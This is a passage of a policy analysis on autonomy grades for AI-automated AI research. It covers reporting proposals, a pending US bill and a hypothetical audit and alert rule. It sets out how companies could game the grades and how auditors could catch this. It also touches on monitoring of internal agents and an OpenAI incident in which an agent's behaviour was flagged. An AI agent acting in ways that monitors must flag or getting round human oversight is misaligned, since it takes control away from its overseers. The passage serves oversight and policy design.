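A randomised trial would give the clearest evidence of acceleration, but such trials have become harder to run. METR (2026) found that its trial of AI's effect on developers' productivity missed the tasks where AI would probably have helped most and some of the keenest AI users, so its estimate was probably too low. METR thinks these gaps arose mainly because developers had come to expect more from AI, although it had also cut their pay from $150 an hour in the original study to $50. An AI company could avoid some of this bias by choosing at random which teams work without agents each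 week, so that nobody decides which tasks to leave out. Those teams would progress much more slowly during the trial.

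## Autonomy grades in reporting rules and how they could be gamed

A company that publishes an autonomy grade voluntarily can choose its own method and stop publishing when the figure becomes awkward. But once a law requires the grade or a government acts on it, the company needs to know in advance how a regulator will count a disputed task, and the regulator needs a way to check the company's count. The company may also start to prefer a low figure. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention.

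### Proposals for compulsory reporting

The proposal from Pistillo and colleagues comes closest to a rule built on grades. It would have companies report automation levels for each category of task on a standard list and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. Anthropic's index gives only company-wide shares, which can hide such a line of research. A task force at the US government's AI standards centre would write the first version. Companies could report to the government confidentially or publish the results in the safety reports that state laws already require.

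Grades show how independently agents work, but not how much harm a bad decision could do. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose that companies also report how much computing power agents can spend on experiments at their own discretion, and which decisions only people may make, such as starting a large training run. Epoch AI's task list doesn't include the decision to relax the monitoring of agents, so a company could hand that decision to AI without changing any grade on the list.

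Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics but no overall grade. One metric tracks how researchers divide their time. Software would use AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen, separating research activities, such as writing code and designing experiments, from work with AI, such as prompting agents and reviewing their output. The company would report the mean and median share of time spent on each activity. Chan and colleagues would treat a shift towards working with AI as strong evidence of automation.

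Time records can't replace grades, because they would look the same for an engineer who spends the day prompting one agent and one who spends it launching twenty. They also miss time spent thinking away from the computer, and they could shift when a company's priorities change, even if automation doesn't. But they are a useful check, because false claims of close supervision would be hard to reconcile with them.

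California's Government Operations Agency has recommended mandatory reporting of automation levels, according to Pistillo and colleagues. The state's announcement, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), describes the aim more broadly as transparency into automated AI research. It also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, defined as a model designing its own successor "without human input". Read literally, this definition would make the cap easy to avoid, because one instruction or approval from a person is human input. The recommendations are not yet law. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

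OpenAI has also called for companies to be required to publicly track their progress towards automated research. Its own reports give agents' success rates by type of task, but no automation levels. If a law let each company choose its own figures, OpenAI and Anthropic could both comply and readers still couldn't compare the two companies.

### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

Representative George Whitesides has introduced a bill in the US Congress under which companies would be asked about work done without human review. In the press release *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, he says the aim is to understand "who is actually training and improving these models".

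The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) is narrower than its title suggests. It applies to agreements under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, tests a company's model before release. Each agreement would have to require the company to disclose, if the agency's director asked, how far it had used AI to develop that model. The bill gives three examples of what the director could request:

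- a usage metric that the company already keeps in the ordinary course of business
- an estimate of how far it used AI "without human review"
- a description of how it made the estimate

The tests would also have to cover the model's ability to do AI research autonomously. The bill sets no threshold, requires no alert, and places no duty on a company that doesn't sign a testing agreement. A company that keeps only a count of lines could hand over that count. Companies might even avoid keeping a more revealing metric so they wouldn't have to disclose it.

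The bill also leaves "human review" undefined. In the earlier invented example of 100,000 lines of code, nobody reviewed 22% and people approved another 45% without comment. The company could report 22% as unreviewed if it counts silent approvals as review, or 67% if it doesn't. Neither figure would show who directed the work. Requiring the company to describe its method helps, because an official could at least see which definition it had used.

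The bill is at an early stage. Whitesides introduced it as H.R. 10180 on 27 August 2026, and the House referred it to its science committee (OurCongress, *To amend the National Institute of Standards and Technology Act*, 2026). PRIA's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, a page on a bill-tracking site, shows one cosponsor, the Republican Pat Harrigan, and no recorded votes.

### An example rule, from log entry to alert

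None of these proposals sets out a complete rule, so here is a hypothetical one. Every quarter, a company must alert a government agency if AI leads at least half of the work, measured in human-equivalent hours, in any of Epoch AI's six phases of research. "Leads" means AL4 or above. Because the rule uses the share of work above a cutoff, nobody has to agree on autonomy weights, which can change the trend a great deal. An alert triggers an inspection but doesn't stop any research.

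Suppose that at 18:00 an engineer asks an agent to find out why a training run keeps slowing down and to prepare a fix. The agent works for five hours. At 08:30 the engineer reads the fix and approves it.

| Stage | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry | The log records the request, the agent's actions and the approval, and marks which messages came from a person. | The company's software |
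| Size and category | The task goes under Run, at an estimated nine human-equivalent hours. | A model, using a published method |
| Grade | The task gets AL4, because the request was high-level and a person approved the result. | A separate grading model |
| Quarterly total | AI clearly leads 48% of the hours in Run. Another 6% could be AL3 or AL4. | The company |
| Check | Graders who haven't seen the company's grades regrade 400 tasks. | An outside auditor |
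| Report | The corrected share for Run is 56%. | The company, with the auditor's signature |
| Alert | Inspectors examine the work in Run and the controls on it. | The government agency |

The company's clear cases alone wouldn't set off the alert, but adding the doubtful ones would. The rule could require an outside audit whenever the share including doubtful cases reaches 50%, and base the alert on the audit's result.

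The auditor picks the 400 tasks at random, weighted by length, so a nine-hour task is nine times as likely to be picked as a one-hour task. In this example, the graders move 9% of the sample up to AL4 and 1% down to AL3, so the company's 48% becomes 56%, with a margin of error of about three points. If the auditor ignored the company's grades and estimated the share from the sample alone, the margin would be about five points.

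If two people spend 15 minutes each on every task, the check takes 200 hours. Checking all six phases would take 1,200 hours a quarter, or 30 working weeks, which is close to the time METR spent on its assessment of Anthropic. California may soon have people to do such work. Its governor says the state recently passed laws to create a registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems.

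The 50% threshold is harder to defend. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's work in August, and some phases were probably well above that average. If Run made up 30% of the work and AI led 60% of it, the overall share would reach 26% with AI leading only about 11% of everything else. The alert for Run would then go off in the first report and in every later quarter that its share stayed above 50%, so the agency would soon learn nothing new from it. It would be more useful to send an alert only when a phase first passes each of several thresholds, such as 25%, 50% and 75%.

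The threshold for Decide, the phase in which a company chooses what to work on, should be lower than for the other phases. Chan and colleagues point out that if high-level direction is the last part left to people, automating it could speed up progress dramatically while hardly changing the metrics. They warn that many of their metrics record automation only after it has happened. Anthropic's AI-led share rose by an average of about 12 points a quarter between February and August, so a report a quarter late could be badly out of date.

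### Lowering the grade without changing the work

A company could stay below the threshold while AI did just as much of the research. Some of the changes that would keep it there could also happen without any intent to deceive.

The most obvious way to game the grades is to have someone approve requests without reading them. Under this rule, one approval at the end makes no difference, because AL4 already allows for it. But a company could set its agents to stop every 20 minutes and ask whether to continue. If an engineer pressed "yes" each time, the log would look like close direction, and a lenient grader would record AL3.

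Researchers' time records could expose this. Suppose the company reports 18,000 human-equivalent hours of work at AL3, but its staff spent only 900 hours prompting the agents and reviewing their output. That is three minutes of attention for each hour's worth of work, which is hard to describe as close direction. Software could collect these records with little labour once it is built, but employees may reasonably object to having their screens monitored. The company could limit the intrusion by recording only a sample of weeks and giving the auditor only team totals.

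To test human approvals, Pistillo and colleagues suggest slipping deliberately flawed proposals in among agents' requests on the most important decisions and counting how many of these people reject. US regulators already require similar tests in other fields. Airport screeners see images of fictitious weapons on their live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the tester already knows. For an AI company, most of the labour would go into writing realistic flaws. An outside tester would also need to see live research decisions, which are among a company's most closely guarded secrets.

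Splitting tasks is harder to detect. An engineer could give an agent a 20-hour job as one request, or as 40 half-hour requests that each end with a person typing "now do the next part". In the split version, a person would seem to have chosen each step, even if the agent had written the whole plan. Measuring work in human-equivalent hours stops the company from gaining by changing the number of tasks, but the split work would still get lower autonomy grades.

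The remedy is to have outside graders follow some whole projects from the original goal to the final result. They would have to read chats, code and meeting notes, and interview the people involved. If each project took 40 hours, grading ten a quarter would take 400 hours. This check reveals the most about a company's plans, so the graders would probably have to work on its premises and publish only their conclusions.

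Pistillo and colleagues' flag for lines of research led entirely by AI has a related weakness. A company could avoid the flag by having a person write the final summary, since AI would no longer lead every task. A flag for lines in which AI leads at least 90% of the hours would be harder to avoid, especially if the company also had to name the tasks that people led.

A company can lower its reported share of AI-led work by relabelling work. Suppose AI leads 5,200 of the 10,000 hours in Run, or 52%. If the company moves 600 hours of human-led work into Run from another category, the share falls to 49%, although nobody has changed how they work. The company could also call some AI-led research "product engineering", which the rule doesn't cover, or move it to a tool that the count leaves out. Incomplete coverage needn't involve deception. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring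 figures cover only its most-used internal platform, and that OpenAI reports monitoring most deployment settings, not all.

Raw volume is useful because work dropped from the count still uses computing power. If computing for internal agents rises 40% in a quarter while the graded work rises 5%, the company should have to explain the gap. There may be an innocent reason, such as a large mathematics project or agents that repeat failed attempts. Reporting total hours in each category would also reveal the sudden extra 600 hours in Run.

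This check takes little extra work, because companies already track their computing for budgeting. The loss of secrecy is a bigger concern. Chan and colleagues rate data on computing use as highly sensitive, because competitors could learn how many resources a company has and how productively it uses them. They suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. An auditor could then compare volume with grades at each company, but the public couldn't.

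Switching to a new grading model can accidentally lower the reported AL4 share. Regrading a fixed sample of old tasks would reveal the change. Suppose an auditor keeps 300 old tasks, of which the old model graded 120 as AL4. The new model grades 102 of those 120 as AL4 and the other 18 as AL3. That 15% drop would be enough to lower a reported share of 48% to 41%. Human graders can drift too, because as people get used to agents, they may start to describe as "close direction" what they once called "a high-level request".

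Two people could grade the 300 reference tasks in about 150 hours. The company shouldn't know which tasks they are, or it could choose a model that grades them correctly but grades other tasks leniently. The auditor would therefore need to hold records of real research, in a locked system at the company if necessary. The auditor would also have to add new tasks every few quarters and grade them alongside the old ones, because a set from 2026 would gradually stop resembling current work.

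All these checks depend on access. Pistillo and colleagues point out that in METR's assessment of Anthropic, a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through. A law that required grades but left access to negotiation would probably produce audits with similar gaps.

### People in the loop in name only

Critics can object that a rule which rewards low autonomy grades will lead companies to hire people just to press "yes". Research would slow down a little, nobody would understand it any better, and companies would record agents' decisions as human ones. In Anthropic's randomised trial, people mostly chose whichever option their agent favoured, so even a conscientious approver may add little.

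This is a convincing argument against capping the share of work at AL4. It is weaker against an alert, because a company that crosses the threshold is inspected rather than penalized. Companies would still want to avoid inspections, so they would have some incentive to add approvals. The government could reduce that incentive further by shortening inspections for companies whose reviewers catch most planted flaws. A company would then gain more from improving its reviews than from adding approvals.

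It also helps to measure what people's involvement achieves. In an incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. A count of human reviews would have recorded this as a prompt success. Pistillo and colleagues would instead measure the time from the agent's action until people had dealt with the problem.

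If a government does want a firm limit, it should limit something harder to fake than a grade, such as how much computing power agents can use without permission. A company's systems can enforce that limit, and an auditor can test it. A list of decisions reserved for people is easier to evade because people can approve work without reviewing it, so it would also need tests of whether they catch planted flaws.

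### Whether subjective grades can support legal duties

Nine people who had built the same model graded its evaluation work from L1 to L4, so a company could fairly ask how a court would decide whether a task was AL3 or AL4. If a fine depended on the grade, lawyers would argue over borderline cases, and companies would design their logs to win those arguments.

Reporting rules can still require subjective grades. Company accounts also contain estimates, such as how much of what customers owe will never be paid. Auditors check the records and methods behind those estimates, though two honest accountants can still reach different figures.

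A law on autonomy grades could work the same way. It would require a company to keep its logs, use the published criteria, report doubtful cases as a range and give auditors access. It would penalize a company for deleting records, hiding a tool from the count or misleading an auditor, but not for giving a grade one level lower than an outside grader would have given. If the auditor repeatedly corrected a company's grades in the same direction, the agency could require a larger sample at the company's expense.

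Emergency powers need firmer evidence than autonomy grades. Pistillo and colleagues mention two bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, that would let federal officials issue emergency orders. An order to shut down a model should depend on facts that officials can establish from a log, such as an agent starting a large training run that the company had reserved for human approval, rather than on whether a share of work is 49% or 51%. The grades could still help officials decide where to look for such facts.
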